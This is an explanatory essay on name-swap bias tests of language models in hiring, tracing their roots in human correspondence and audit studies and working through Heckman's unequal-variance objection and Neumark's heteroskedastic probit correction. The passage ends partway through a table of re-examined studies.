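# Unobserved variance and the validity of name-swap bias tests of language models

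## Name-swap tests and the field experiments they copy

A name-swap test checks whether a language model treats people differently based on the race or gender their names suggest. The tester gives the model two copies of a job application that differ only in the applicant's name, records the decision on each, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of applications. If the model accepts copies with the name Emily more often than copies with the name Lakisha, researchers usually report the gap as bias.

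Social scientists developed the design behind name-swap tests to study human employers, long before language models existed, and they have disagreed for decades about what it proves. In *Detecting Discrimination*, the economist James Heckman (1998) concluded that such experiments can find discrimination where none exists and hide it where it does. One of his arguments, worked out earlier with Peter Siegelman, concerns variance. Two groups can have the same average ability but differ in how widely their members spread around it, and a yes/no hiring decision can turn that difference in spread into a difference in success rates. This raises the question of whether a gap between names in a language model's decisions can also be a statistical artefact.

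### Testers in person

Economists first looked for discrimination in survey data. They compared the pay or employment of Black and White workers with similar schooling and experience, and attributed any remaining difference to employers. But an employer sees far more of an applicant than a survey records, so two workers who look alike to the researcher may look different to the employer. Controlling for more variables does not reliably help. Bertrand and Duflo (2016) point out in *Field Experiments on Discrimination* that minority workers may already have moved into the industries that treat them fairly, so a comparison within industries would miss the discrimination they moved to avoid.

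An audit study avoids this problem by creating the applicants. The researcher trains pairs of testers who match on everything that ought to matter but differ in race or sex, then sends both to seek the same job, home or loan. Bertrand and Duflo describe two well-known cases. In Philadelphia, two male and two female college students applied in person to wait tables at 65 restaurants. The results pointed to discrimination against women at expensive restaurants and in their favour at cheap ones. In the Chicago area, 38 testers followed a fixed script to bargain over 306 cars at 153 dealerships, and dealers quoted White men lower prices than they quoted White women or Black customers of either sex.

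Researchers matched testers on height, weight, age, dialect, dress and hairstyle and rehearsed them for days, but an employer could still notice a difference the researchers had missed. The testers also knew the purpose of the study. In one project, their first day of training included an introduction to employment discrimination, and a tester who expected prejudice could unintentionally behave in a way that produced the expected result. Live testers were also expensive, so a study had few pairs, and one badly matched pair could account for its findings.

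### Applicants on paper

A correspondence study uses no tester. Instead, the researcher writes fictitious applications, assigns names to them at random, sends them to real employers and waits for calls. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, made the method famous. Between July 2001 and May 2002, the two economists answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs.

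They started from real résumés on two job sites, removed the names and contact details, and moved Boston careers to Chicago and Chicago careers to Boston so that no invented applicant would too closely resemble a local job seeker. Using Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979, they picked first names far more common in one racial group than in the other. They then surveyed people in public places in Chicago to check whether they associated the names with the intended race. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black names in the birth records, because many respondents did not recognize them as such. They answered most advertisements with four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly assigned a Black name to one of each kind.

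Employers phoned or e-mailed to arrange an interview for 9.65% of the 2,435 résumés with White names and 6.45% of the 2,435 with Black names. The callback gap is the difference between these rates, here 3.20 percentage points. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimate that a White name raised the callback rate by as much as eight more years of experience would. No applicant received a callback for 83% of the advertisements, so these contributed nothing to the gap. Employers favoured White applicants for 8.4% of advertisements and Black applicants for 3.5%.

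Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned names to résumés at random. The same résumé went out sometimes under a White name and sometimes under a Black one, so better degrees or longer careers could not systematically favour either group. A standard test showed that chance alone would produce so large a gap in callbacks less than once in ten thousand tries. They concluded that the gap "can solely be attributed to the name manipulation". That is correct as a claim about cause, but it leaves open how the name led to the decision. A name may suggest social class as well as race, for instance. To check this, they compared callbacks for individual names with the education of mothers who chose those names, and found little relationship. They also conceded that a callback is a crude outcome, which does not show who would have got the job or at what wage.

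The second benchmark, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022), is much larger. The researchers applied repeatedly to the same companies to find out which ones discriminate. They chose 108 large firms and sampled up to 125 entry-level vacancies at each, every one in a different county. Each vacancy received up to eight applications, sent in pairs with one Black and one White name, usually a day or two apart to avoid detection. They sent 83,643 applications in all. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 points. The gap varied widely among firms, and the most discriminatory fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

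A callback gap is hard to interpret without the callback rate. The gaps in the two benchmarks are fairly close in percentage points, 3.2 against 2.1, but they differ much more as proportions. White names brought 50% more callbacks in the older study and 9% more in the newer one. The main reason is that Kline and colleagues' applicants heard back about three times as often, so a gap of similar size in points is a much smaller share of their callback rate.

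### The same test on a language model

Gao, Jiang and Yan's *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) is a useful example because it follows the field experiments closely. They took 6,006 real American job postings and built four pairs of fictitious candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two profiles in a pair have the same education, work history, age and gender, and differ only in their names, which come from the two field experiments' lists.

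Suppose the posting is for a customer-service associate at a shop in Columbus, Ohio. The first prompt instructs the model to act as a hiring manager and decide whether the candidate should get a phone interview. It gives the firm, job title, location and date of the posting, followed by the profile of Emily Walsh, who has an associate degree and has held two jobs in local stores. It ends with "Answer with exactly one word: yes or no." The second prompt is identical except that the candidate's name is Lakisha Washington.

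The researchers send the two prompts as separate requests, with the model's temperature set to zero. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and at zero the model returns the word it assigns the highest probability. A program then searches each reply for a yes or a no and drops any reply that contains neither.

Every pair now falls into one of four groups. Both candidates get a yes, both get a no, only the White name gets a yes, or only the Black name does. Call the number of pairs N, the pairs with two yeses a, the pairs in which only the White name succeeds b, and those in which only the Black name succeeds c. The White callback rate is (a + b)/N and the Black rate is (a + c)/N. Subtract one from the other and a drops out:

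callback gap = (b − c)/N

Only discordant pairs, those in which the name changed the answer, affect the result. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, the change favoured the White name in 953 pairs (b) and went against it in 443 (c). The difference is 510 out of 24,024 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. Gao and colleagues compare this with a human gap of 1.6 points, which they attribute to the Fortune 500 experiment, and conclude that the model's gap is larger. But that experiment's headline figure is 2.1 points, which is practically equal to the model's gap.

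Gao and colleagues use McNemar's test to judge whether chance could explain the result. If names made no systematic difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour either name, so the 1,396 discordant pairs should split into about 698 for each name, give or take about 19. The count of 953 is more than thirteen times that margin from 698. Because the four pairs that share each posting are not independent, the researchers also resampled whole postings, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points for the gap. The gap can be near zero even when the name often changes the answer. For GPT-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, the name changed the answer in 2,803 pairs, but these split 1,382 to 1,421 and almost cancelled out.

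Name-swap tests improve on the field experiments in one respect, because the two texts in every pair can be identical except for the name. Bertrand and Mullainathan could hardly send one employer the same résumé under two names, so the four résumés each employer received differed in content, and randomisation evened out those differences only across many advertisements. A model can receive both versions of the same text, and since each request starts afresh, the first doesn't affect the second.

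The test still depends on the name signaling race and gender to the model. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) checked this by asking the models to report the race and gender of each fictitious applicant, having changed pronouns and other traces of identity along with the name. In most cases the answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time, about as well as names work on human readers. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) vary honorifics, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive adjectives together with names, on the grounds that real résumés carry several such cues at once. This is more realistic than a pure name swap but harder to interpret, because it takes a further experiment to tell which cues caused a difference between versions.

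### Three answer formats

Testers commonly ask a model for its decision in one of three formats. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models on the same profiles in all three. In the yes/no format, the model returns 1 to shortlist the applicant and 0 to decline. In the rating format, it scores the application's priority from 1 to 5. In the ranking format, it receives four applications together and orders them, with ties allowed.

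Each answer format measures a different quantity. Yes/no answers give a callback gap that readers can compare with the human benchmarks. Ratings give a difference between average scores, which can reveal a preference too small to change any yes/no answer. Rankings give a difference in average position, with the complication that the applicants compete within one prompt. When the four applications were identical apart from the names, the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's experiment ranked them as tied every time, so only sets that mixed stronger and weaker applications could show a preference.

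### Scores, cutoffs and two kinds of discrimination

Economists assume that an employer's yes or no reflects a continuous evaluation, called the latent score, and that the employer says yes when the score exceeds a cutoff. Neumark (2012) uses a rule of this kind in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*. The score adds up what the application shows, what it leaves out and any penalty for the applicant's group, and the applicant gets an interview if the total is high enough. The researcher sees only the answer, not the score or the cutoff. With ratings, the cutoff can be explicit. In a separate analysis of real applicants, Gaebler and colleagues counted everyone at or above a chosen rating as selected.

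A small example shows how these quantities relate to the callback gap. Suppose the cutoff is 60 and an employer deducts three points from every applicant with a Black name. An application worth 75 succeeds under either name, and one worth 50 fails under either. The deduction changes the outcome only for applications worth more than 60 and no more than 63. The callback gap is therefore the share of applications in that range, and the gap alone is not enough to infer the three-point penalty.

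Taste-based discrimination is a deduction for group membership itself, whatever the employer believes about the applicant's ability. The idea goes back to Gary Becker, who in 1957 modelled employers who dislike hiring members of a minority and will give up some profit to avoid it. In statistical discrimination, the employer uses the applicant's group to guess at relevant facts that the application leaves out. An employer who believes that one group is less productive on average will mark down its members even when their applications look as good as others', and may do so purely for profit, without any distaste for the group.

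A correspondence study measures both kinds of discrimination together. Neumark, who later reanalysed the Boston and Chicago data with the variance objection in mind, regards the combined effect as discrimination under American law, since the law does not let employers fill gaps in an application with assumptions about race or sex. Separating the two kinds is harder. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, the gap was 4.1 percentage points among stronger résumés and 2.3 among weaker ones. They took this as a difficulty for the statistical account, because a fuller, stronger résumé might be expected to leave less to guesswork and so narrow a gap caused by statistical discrimination. The evidence is weak, though, since the gain from a stronger résumé narrowly missed significance at the usual 5% level for White names and was far from significant for Black names.

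## How unequal variance produces a false gap

In 1993 Heckman and Siegelman considered an employer who doesn't dislike either group, doesn't think either is less productive on average, and holds everyone to the same cutoff. The groups' success rates can still differ if traits that applications don't show vary more in one group than in the other.

Heckman restated this argument in 1998. Unlike the objections to live testers, it also applies to correspondence studies. Neumark stresses that it applies even to an ideal study in which the groups have equal averages on every observed and unobserved characteristic.

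### The hiring rule

Write X for the qualifications that the application shows and β for the weight the employer gives them. U stands for the unobservables, the determinants of productivity that the application does not show, and k for the cutoff. The level effect, γ (gamma), is the amount that a Black name adds to the latent score, so a penalty makes it negative. The employer says yes to a White applicant if

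βX + U > k

and to a Black applicant if

βX + U + γ > k

The researcher picks one value of X for both groups, called the standardisation level. Its distance from the cutoff is d = βX − k. When d is negative, the applicant succeeds only if their hidden traits make up the shortfall. When d is positive, the applicant succeeds unless those traits are bad enough to use up the margin.

The model treats U as random. It follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, around an average of zero in both groups, but its standard deviation σ, which measures spread, may differ between them. With no penalty, an applicant succeeds if U is greater than −d. The chance of that depends on how large d is compared with the spread:

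White yes rate = Φ(d / σ_W)

Black yes rate = Φ((d + γ) / σ_B)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(−1) is 15.9%. Economists call a model of this form a probit.

If γ is zero, the employer applies the same rule to everyone, and the two formulas differ only in σ. When the spreads are unequal, the yes rates then match only if d is zero, that is, if the researcher happens to write applications that fall exactly at the cutoff.

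### Weak applications favour the more varied group

In this example, the standard deviation is 1.5 for White applicants and 1 for Black applicants, which gives variances of 2.25 and 1, the values in Heckman's illustration. Neither group faces a penalty.

| Strength of the application | White yes rate | Black yes rate | Gap, rounded to whole points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two units below the cutoff | 9.1% | 2.3% | 7 in favour of White applicants |
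| One unit below | 25.2% | 15.9% | 9 in favour of White applicants |
| At the cutoff | 50.0% | 50.0% | None |
| One unit above | 74.8% | 84.1% | 9 in favour of Black applicants |
| Two units above | 90.9% | 97.7% | 7 in favour of Black applicants |

An applicant one unit below the cutoff passes only if their hidden traits are more than one unit better than average. One unit is two thirds of a standard deviation among White applicants, so about a quarter of them pass. Among Black applicants it is a full standard deviation, so fewer than one in six pass. An applicant one unit above the cutoff fails only if their hidden traits are at least one unit worse than average, which is also more common among White applicants because their hidden traits vary more. The White group therefore passes more often when applications are weak and less often when they are strong.

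Neumark explains the same result from the employer's side. The employer cannot see the hidden traits but knows that they vary more among White applicants, and so correctly concludes that a White applicant with a weak résumé is more likely to be good enough than a Black applicant with the same résumé. An employer can reach this conclusion without disliking Black applicants or believing that they are worse on average.

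The gaps in the table are symmetrical in percentage points but not in proportion. Black applicants succeed a quarter as often as White applicants two units below the cutoff, and 1.08 times as often two units above it. A study that uses weak applications can therefore find a large proportional gap in callback rates even if a difference in spread is the only cause.

Unequal spread can also hide discrimination. In a second case, Heckman supposes that employers set the cutoff a quarter of a unit higher for Black applicants, which means γ is −0.25. With that penalty added to the example, applications three quarters of a unit above the ordinary cutoff have a yes rate of 69.1% in both groups, and a researcher would report no discrimination. For applications a full unit above it, 77.3% of Black applicants succeed against 74.8% of White applicants, so the gap favours the group that employers are penalising.

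A study with a single standardisation level cannot tell unequal spreads from a penalty. The rates of 25.2% and 15.9% could come from unequal spreads and no penalty, as in the table, or from a spread of 1.5 in both groups and a penalty of half a unit. The researcher has two yes rates but three unknowns: the distance from the cutoff, the penalty and the ratio of the spreads. Economists say that such data do not identify discrimination, and more applications of the same quality would not help. Neumark's correction gets the missing information from applications of differing quality.

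### Four premises

The argument rests on four premises:

1. The decision is a yes or no that depends on whether a score exceeds a cutoff.
2. Unobservables affect that score.
3. The unobservables vary more in one group than in the other.
4. The researcher holds the test applicants to a narrow range of qualifications.

Without the cutoff, unequal variance does not produce a false gap. Suppose employers offer each applicant a wage equal to the applicant's productivity, plus γ if the name is Black. The difference between the groups' average offers is then γ plus the difference between their average unobservables, whatever the standard deviations are. If the average unobservables are equal, only γ remains.

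Suppose applicants in both groups are worth $20 an hour on average, with a standard deviation of $3 for White applicants and $2 for Black applicants. Employers who pay people what they are worth will offer both groups $20 on average. Employers who instead interview anyone worth more than $22 will interview 25.2% of the White applicants and 15.9% of the Black applicants, the same rates as before. The applicants are the same in both cases, but the gap appears only when employers answer yes or no instead of offering a wage.

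The Chicago car-buying audit, which Siegelman ran with Ian Ayres, had a continuous outcome. According to the National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004), dealers' opening offers averaged about $1,000 above their own cost for White men and about $1,935 above it for Black men. Greater variety among the customers of one race could not by itself produce that difference in averages. The figures do not separate distaste from statistical discrimination, because dealers might have believed that Black men would pay more on average, but the variance objection does not apply to them as it does to a callback gap.

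The second premise fails if an application shows everything the employer cares about, because nothing unobserved is left to vary. Everyone above the cutoff then succeeds, whatever their group. Real résumés show much less than this, though a fuller one leaves less unobserved variation. Halving both standard deviations in the example has the same effect as doubling the distance from the cutoff. For applications one unit below the cutoff, the yes rates fall to 9.1% and 2.3%, and the gap shrinks from nine points to seven. It would approach zero if both standard deviations kept falling.

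The third premise is an empirical claim that a correspondence study is not designed to test. Neumark and Rich point out in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* that nothing in the method rules out unequal variances, which economists have assumed since their early models of statistical discrimination. Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain, who published one of those models in 1977, thought it plausible that unobservables vary more among Black workers. This is the opposite of the worked example and would reverse the direction of every gap in the table. In research from 1999, Neumark found no evidence that employers have better information about White workers than about Black workers. His estimates suggested the opposite, but they were imprecise.

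The researcher has the most direct control over the fourth premise. If half the test applications were one unit below the cutoff and half one unit above, the gaps would cancel, and each group would have an overall yes rate of 50%. Neumark and Rich also argue that a study would be free of this bias if its applicants had the same range of qualifications as real applicants. However, if most real applicants fall below the cutoff, the more varied group will still get more yeses, even without any penalty on the other group. Real applicants would face that gap too, so it would no longer result from the researcher's choice of résumé quality.

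The assumption of a bell curve matters less than any of the four, since Heckman's argument works for symmetric distributions generally. The form of the hiring rule matters more, because the model assumes that more productive applicants always do better, whereas some employers may want the person whose skills best match the job and reject anyone who seems overqualified. Neumark accepts that conclusions drawn from the cutoff model need not hold under such a rule.

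### Does the argument explain the American results?

Heckman reviewed three audits from the early 1990s in which live testers applied for jobs in pairs, one Black and one White. The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, ran two of them, and the third used similar methods in Denver. In Chicago and Denver, employers treated the two testers alike about 86% of the time, either offering both the job or turning both down. Heckman wrote that "only a zealot" could find pervasive discrimination in such figures. He added that even the remaining disparity might reflect only the standardisation level, which researchers rarely report.

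In a footnote that Neumark quotes, he suggested that the combination of weak test applicants and a wider spread among White workers "seems to rationalize" the evidence of discrimination against Black applicants. This is the case in the upper half of the worked example's table. The last column below gives the Black standard deviation, as a multiple of the White one, that would produce each city's result in the model with no penalty.

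| City | Pairs of applications | White testers offered the job | Black testers offered the job | Black spread needed, relative to White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 197 | 20.8% | 15.7% | 0.81 |
| Washington | 241 | 35.7% | 22.4% | 0.48 |
| Denver | 145 | 20.7% | 24.1% | 1.16 |

Heckman's suggestion plausibly explains the Chicago result. To explain Washington's, hidden traits would have to vary less than half as much among Black testers as among White ones, which is a large difference to assume. To explain Denver's, they would have to vary more among Black testers, though the two testers had different outcomes in only 19 of the city's paired tests (7 favouring the White tester and 12 the Black one), so that result could easily be chance. Each city also used only a few pairs of testers, and individual testers may account for some of the variation. Still, one fixed difference in spread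 between Black and White workers does not explain all three results.

Correspondence studies have lower success rates, so a smaller difference in variance can explain their gaps. If the standard deviation were about 14% smaller for Black applicants than for White applicants, that would produce Bertrand and Mullainathan's entire callback gap with no penalty. A 9% difference would be enough for the much smaller proportional gap that Kline and colleagues found at large firms. Both differences are too small to rule out by intuition.

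Neumark's reply to Heckman is that we don't know whether the test applicants were weak or strong, or which group's unobservables vary more. Without knowing both, nobody can say whether the bias exaggerates discrimination or conceals it. Researchers have no obvious way to compare their invented applicants with the real applicants for the same jobs, and they have reasons to make them too strong or too weak. Weak applications get so few callbacks that a study has little statistical power, while very strong ones may put off employers who expect the applicant to get a better offer elsewhere.

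On the first point, Heckman's position is stronger than this reply suggests. The formulas require comparing applicants with the cutoff, not with other applicants, and the yes rate provides that comparison. If White applicants face no penalty and fewer than half of them succeed, then d must be negative. Fewer than half succeeded in all three cities and in both large résumé experiments. Inferring d from the yes rate assumes that a low rate reflects low scores, but an employer who has already filled the post will ignore strong applications too. Still, if the model is right, most field experiments lie on the weak side of the cutoff, where the more varied group has the advantage. Neumark's second point stands, because we cannot tell from a callback gap alone which group is more varied.

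### An employer who sees only paper

Neumark himself raises a further difficulty with applying the model to a correspondence study. The formulas give probabilities, such as a 25.2% chance of a yes, so something has to make the outcome vary from one employer to the next. In an audit, this variation comes from the live testers, who differ in ways that employers notice and researchers do not record. But a fictitious applicant on paper has no hidden traits to notice, so every employer sees only the same X.

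Employers who reason the same way from the same information should make the same decision. Neumark and Rich describe an employer who calls applicants if they are likely enough to clear the productivity cutoff. Suppose "likely enough" means at least a 20% chance. For applications one unit below the cutoff, the White applicant's chance is 25.2% and the Black applicant's is 15.9%, so every employer would call only the White applicant. For applications one unit above it, both chances are far higher than 20%, so every employer would call both applicants. If employers instead required at least an 80% chance, the stronger applications would produce a gap of 100 points in favour of Black applicants. In field experiments, similar résumés succeed with some employers and fail with others, rather than producing all-or-nothing results like these.

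A false gap arises only if decisions vary more for one group than for the other. Some firms are desperate for staff and others are choosy, and the full model includes a term for this, but these differences don't produce a false gap because they affect both groups alike. If each firm judged applicants by their expected productivity, it would assume average hidden traits for everyone, and the two groups would have the same yes rate at every standardisation level.

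Neumark suggests two ways this could happen. First, firms may differ in how productive a worker's hidden traits would be for them, and these differences may grow in proportion to the traits. The group whose traits vary more would then also get more varied evaluations across firms. Second, employers may misjudge applicants' hidden traits because they guess at them instead of assuming they are average, and the guesses may vary as much as the traits do within the applicant's group. In the worked example, about a quarter of employers would guess that a White applicant's hidden traits are good enough to offset a one-unit shortfall, and fewer than one in six would guess the same of a Black applicant.

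Either account makes the formulas valid for paper applications, but Neumark offers them as assumptions that would justify the model, not as findings about how employers read résumés. Both accounts also allow firms' standards to differ, which weakens the effect of unequal variance. Suppose employers guess as in the second account and firms' standards vary with a standard deviation of 1. The total spread becomes 1.80 for White applicants and 1.41 for Black applicants, so the two spreads are closer than before. For applications one unit below the average firm's cutoff, the yes rates are 29.0% and 24.0%, and the false gap falls from nine points to five.

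## Neumark's correction and its record on human employers

Neumark's correction compares how much each group benefits from better qualifications. When hidden traits vary more within a group, success depends more on those traits, so a better résumé helps less. A researcher who sends applications of at least two quality levels can therefore infer which group's hidden traits vary more.

The inference depends on the assumption that employers give qualifications the same weight, β, in both groups.

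### Solving for the penalty by hand

Take the earlier example, in which hidden traits have a standard deviation of 1.5 among White applicants and 1 among Black applicants, and nobody faces a penalty. A researcher who knows none of this sends out weaker applications, one unit below the cutoff, and better ones, half a unit below it. The yes rates are:

| | Weaker applications | Better applications |
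|---|---|---|
| White names | 25.2% | 36.9% |
| Black names | 15.9% | 30.9% |

White applicants lead by about nine points among the weaker applications and six among the better ones. An ordinary analysis would report discrimination.

The researcher first converts each rate into a distance from the cutoff, using the inverse of the normal distribution. A yes rate of 25.2% means the application was 0.67 standard deviations below the cutoff, and 36.9% means it was 0.33 below. For Black applicants, the distances are 1.00 and 0.50.

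The better application therefore moved White applicants up by 0.33 standard deviations and Black applicants by 0.50. These are the probit slopes, and each equals the value of the improvement divided by the group's own standard deviation. If employers valued the improvement equally for both groups, the slopes differ only because the standard deviations do. The Black slope is 1.5 times the White slope, so the White standard deviation must be 1.5 times the Black one.

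The last step puts both groups on one scale. The Black standard deviation is 0.67 White standard deviations. The weaker Black application was 1.00 Black standard deviations below the cutoff, or 0.67 White standard deviations, the same as the weaker White application. The penalty γ is the difference between the two positions, so it is zero. The better applications give the same answer, since 0.50 Black standard deviations equals 0.33 White standard deviations.

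The second level of quality also rules out the rival explanation, a penalty of half a unit with a spread of 1.5 for both groups. In that case, the better applications would have succeeded 25.2% of the time under Black names, not 30.9%.

### The heteroskedastic probit

Real studies vary many qualifications at once, and chance affects every rate. Neumark therefore estimates all the quantities together with a heteroskedastic probit, a model of yes/no outcomes that lets the spread differ by group:

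yes rate = Φ((βX − k + γR) / exp(ωR))

R is 1 for a Black name and 0 for a White name. The denominator is the standard deviation of the unobservables. It is exp(ω) for Black applicants and is fixed at 1 for White applicants, because only the ratio of the two standard deviations can be estimated from the data. The estimates of β, k, γ and ω are the values that make the observed callbacks most probable. If ω is zero, the standard deviations are equal and the model is an ordinary probit.

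The penalty γ is in units of the latent score, but researchers want to know what it does to callbacks. Write s for the denominator, z for the whole fraction inside Φ, and φ(z) for the height of the bell curve at z. The effect of race on the yes rate then splits into two parts:

level effect = φ(z) × γ / s

variance effect = −φ(z) × z × ω

Researchers usually calculate the level and variance effects at the average values in their sample. The level effect is the penalty converted into percentage points. The variance effect is zero for an application at the cutoff, where z is zero. Below the cutoff z is negative, so a wider spread for Black applicants (a positive ω) raises their yes rate. In the worked example the level effect is zero, so the variance effect accounts for the whole gap of about eight points against Black applicants.

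Neumark's correction works only if the qualifications change some employers' decisions. If they don't, both slopes are zero and their ratio is meaningless. Few correspondence studies meet this condition, because researchers usually try to make their invented applicants equally good.

### Unequal weights or unequal spread

The equal-weight assumption can fail in several ways. A year of schooling may signal more for White applicants if they attended better schools on average, although researchers can limit this problem by giving both groups addresses in the same areas. Heckman and Siegelman also suggested that employers might discriminate against highly educated Black applicants but not against less educated ones, a problem that matching addresses would not prevent.

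Neumark can partly test the assumption when the résumés vary in several qualifications. If only the spread differs, the ratio of the Black coefficient to the White coefficient should be the same for every qualification. In the worked example it is 1.5 for the improvement in quality, so it should also be 1.5 for a foreign language or an academic prize. If the ratio for languages were 0.8, employers would be weighing at least one qualification differently by race. Statisticians call this an overidentification test because there is more than one way to calculate the same quantity from the data.

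The test cannot detect a real difference between groups if every coefficient differs by the same multiple. The sociologist Paul Allison had already warned of this problem with his own tests in a different setting. Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, examined promotions among 301 male and 177 female biochemists. Each published article raised the odds of promotion by about 8% for men and 4% for women. Departments may have rewarded women less for the same work, or unrecorded influences on promotion may have varied more among women. Once Allison allowed for unequal variation in those influences, the difference in the reward for articles was no longer statistically significant. But if all the true coefficients were 40% lower for women, his method would attribute the difference to greater unrecorded variation among women, even with a larger sample.

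In the worked example, suppose instead that hidden traits have a standard deviation of 1.5 in both groups, and that employers deduct half a unit from weaker Black applicants and a quarter of a unit from stronger ones. The four yes rates are then exactly those in the table. Neumark's calculation again gives a penalty of zero, even though employers now penalize every Black applicant.

Neumark acknowledges that passing the test does not rule out such a case, but thinks it unlikely when a study varies many qualifications. That seems too optimistic, because an employer who reads résumés with Black names less carefully would give less weight to everything in them, and might well do so in roughly equal proportion. This would shrink every coefficient for Black applicants, just as a wider spread in their unobserved qualifications would.

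Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, make a more general objection to methods of this kind. To get an estimate, a researcher has to assume that something is equal across groups, such as the weights, the spreads or the starting points, and a method that avoids one of these assumptions has to make another. Different assumptions can fit the data equally well and give very different estimates. They report that Richard Williams made similar comments in 2009, based on simulations. They propose measuring the latent score better, with several indicators. A correspondence study can rarely do this because an employer who doesn't call leaves no further evidence, but a researcher can ask a language model for a rating.

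The political scientists Luke Keele and David Park point out in *Difficult Choices* (2006) that the heteroskedastic probit is mathematically identical to a model in which everyone has the same spread and the average score follows a more complicated formula. No one can tell from yes/no data which description is true. Neumark's method therefore supports a conclusion about γ only if there are other grounds for accepting equal weights.

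### What the simulations found

Neumark tested the method on simulated data with a known penalty. He gave White applicants 2.25 times the variance of Black applicants, as Heckman had, and generated 2,000 applicants of each race at a time. With no penalty in the data, an ordinary probit produced false gaps of up to about ten points in either direction, depending on the quality of the applications. Adding a second level of quality but keeping the ordinary probit reduced the bias only a little. With the heteroskedastic probit, the average estimate over 5,000 runs at each pair of quality levels was practically equal to the true penalty, both when that was zero and when it was half a unit. Individual estimates varied much more when the yes rates were close to 0% or 100%.

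Neumark then violated the equal-weight assumption by making qualifications count 1.1 times or twice as much for White applicants, while the estimation still treated the weights as equal. With no penalty in the data, the estimates still averaged zero. With a real penalty, they had the right sign but were too large over much of the range, slightly for the smaller violation and more for the larger one.

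This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Neumark had set the cutoff at zero. He notes that the results are less clear-cut otherwise, and the algebra shows why. If qualifications count b times as much for White applicants, the method estimates

bγ − (b − 1)k

instead of γ. When k is zero, a true penalty of zero gives an estimate of zero. When k isn't zero, the second term produces a penalty out of nothing. Here k is the distance from a baseline application up to the cutoff, in White standard deviations. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, weaker résumés with White names had a callback rate of 8.5%, which puts them about 1.4 standard deviations below the cutoff. If those résumés are the baseline and b is 1.1, the method would find a penalty of 0.14 standard deviations even if employers treated baseline applicants identically. The whole callback gap in that experiment corresponds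 to a penalty of only about 0.22 if the spreads are equal.

The simulated traits also followed a bell curve, as the method assumes. Neumark accepts that he needs an assumption of this kind. He cites a result by the econometrician Charles Manski, which implies that researchers studying a yes/no outcome in two groups cannot separate γ from a difference in spread unless they specify the shape of the distribution.

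The estimated penalty can depend on the choice of shape. With the logistic curve, which is also symmetrical, the four rates in the worked example still give a penalty within about 0.01 White standard deviations of zero. With an exponential curve, which has a long tail on one side, the same rates give a penalty of about 0.10 against Black applicants. The choice can matter because callback rates of 6% to 10% depend on the tails, where curves that look alike in the middle can differ a good deal.

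### Boston and Chicago again

Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out both weaker and stronger résumés, so their data suit the correction, but these two broad categories are not enough. Callbacks rose with the stronger résumés from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names and from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. From these rates, the hand calculation implies that hidden traits vary more than three times as much among Black applicants and that employers impose a penalty of nearly four White standard deviations. Neither result is believable, because the calculation divides by the rise in the Black rate, which was half a point and could easily be chance.

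Neumark instead used the individual items on the résumés, some of which had clearer effects. Special skills, such as a foreign language, raised the callback rate by more than five percentage points, and academic honours raised it by about four in the full sample. He estimated four versions of the model, for all applicants and for women only, each with and without information about the applicant's neighbourhood.

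An ordinary probit gave a gap of 3.0 points in all four. The heteroskedastic probit gave a slightly smaller overall gap, between 2.4 and 2.7 points. That gap combined a level effect of 5.4 to 8.6 points against Black applicants with a variance effect of 2.8 to 6.2 points in their favour. Hidden traits appeared to vary 1.15 to 1.37 times as much among Black applicants as among White ones, the reverse of what Heckman had suggested. Because most applications were below the cutoff, the wider spread would have helped Black applicants and masked part of the penalty.

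Neumark concludes that correcting for unequal spread gives stronger evidence of discrimination. The corrected estimate is larger but much less certain. The ordinary gap was four to five times its standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves an estimate. An estimate usually needs to be about twice its standard error to count as statistically significant. The level effect reached that threshold in only one of the four versions, and in the weakest it was 5.4 points with a standard error of 4.0. None of the ratios of standard deviations differed significantly from 1, so the data are compatible with equal spreads, in which case the original gap of 3 points needed no correction.

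The real uncertainty may be larger still. Keele and Park simulated a heteroskedastic probit with 1,000 observations and every assumption satisfied. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 82% to 86% of the time, compared with 92% to 95% for an ordinary probit. The shortfall may be smaller in Neumark's case because his sample is larger and his model estimates only a single difference in spread between races. Keele and Park's model let two continuous variables affect the spread, which is harder to estimate.

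The overidentification test did not reject equal weights in any version, with p-values between 0.17 and 0.62. Because a low p-value counts against the assumption, Neumark thought 0.17 low enough to repeat the analysis with fewer qualifications. He kept those with larger coefficients for White applicants than for Black applicants, and obtained level effects of 7.7 to 9.0 points and p-values of 0.68 to 0.92. These results are weak confirmation, because dropping the other qualifications would tend to make the estimated spread larger for Black applicants than for White applicants and make the remaining coefficient ratios agree.

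### Ten studies re-examined

In 2019 Neumark and Rich applied the correction to every study they could find that had suitable data and tested for the usual kinds of discrimination, such as by race or sexual orientation. There were ten such studies, six about jobs and four about rented housing, and all had originally found discrimination.

The table gives their results for jobs in percentage points, with the standard error of each level effect in brackets. A minus sign means the named group received fewer callbacks. The last column gives the named group's standard deviation divided by the comparison group's.

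| Group | Country | Ordinary gap | Level effect | Ratio of spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish men, callbacks | Belgium | −8.2 | +4.4 (6.8) | 0.49 |
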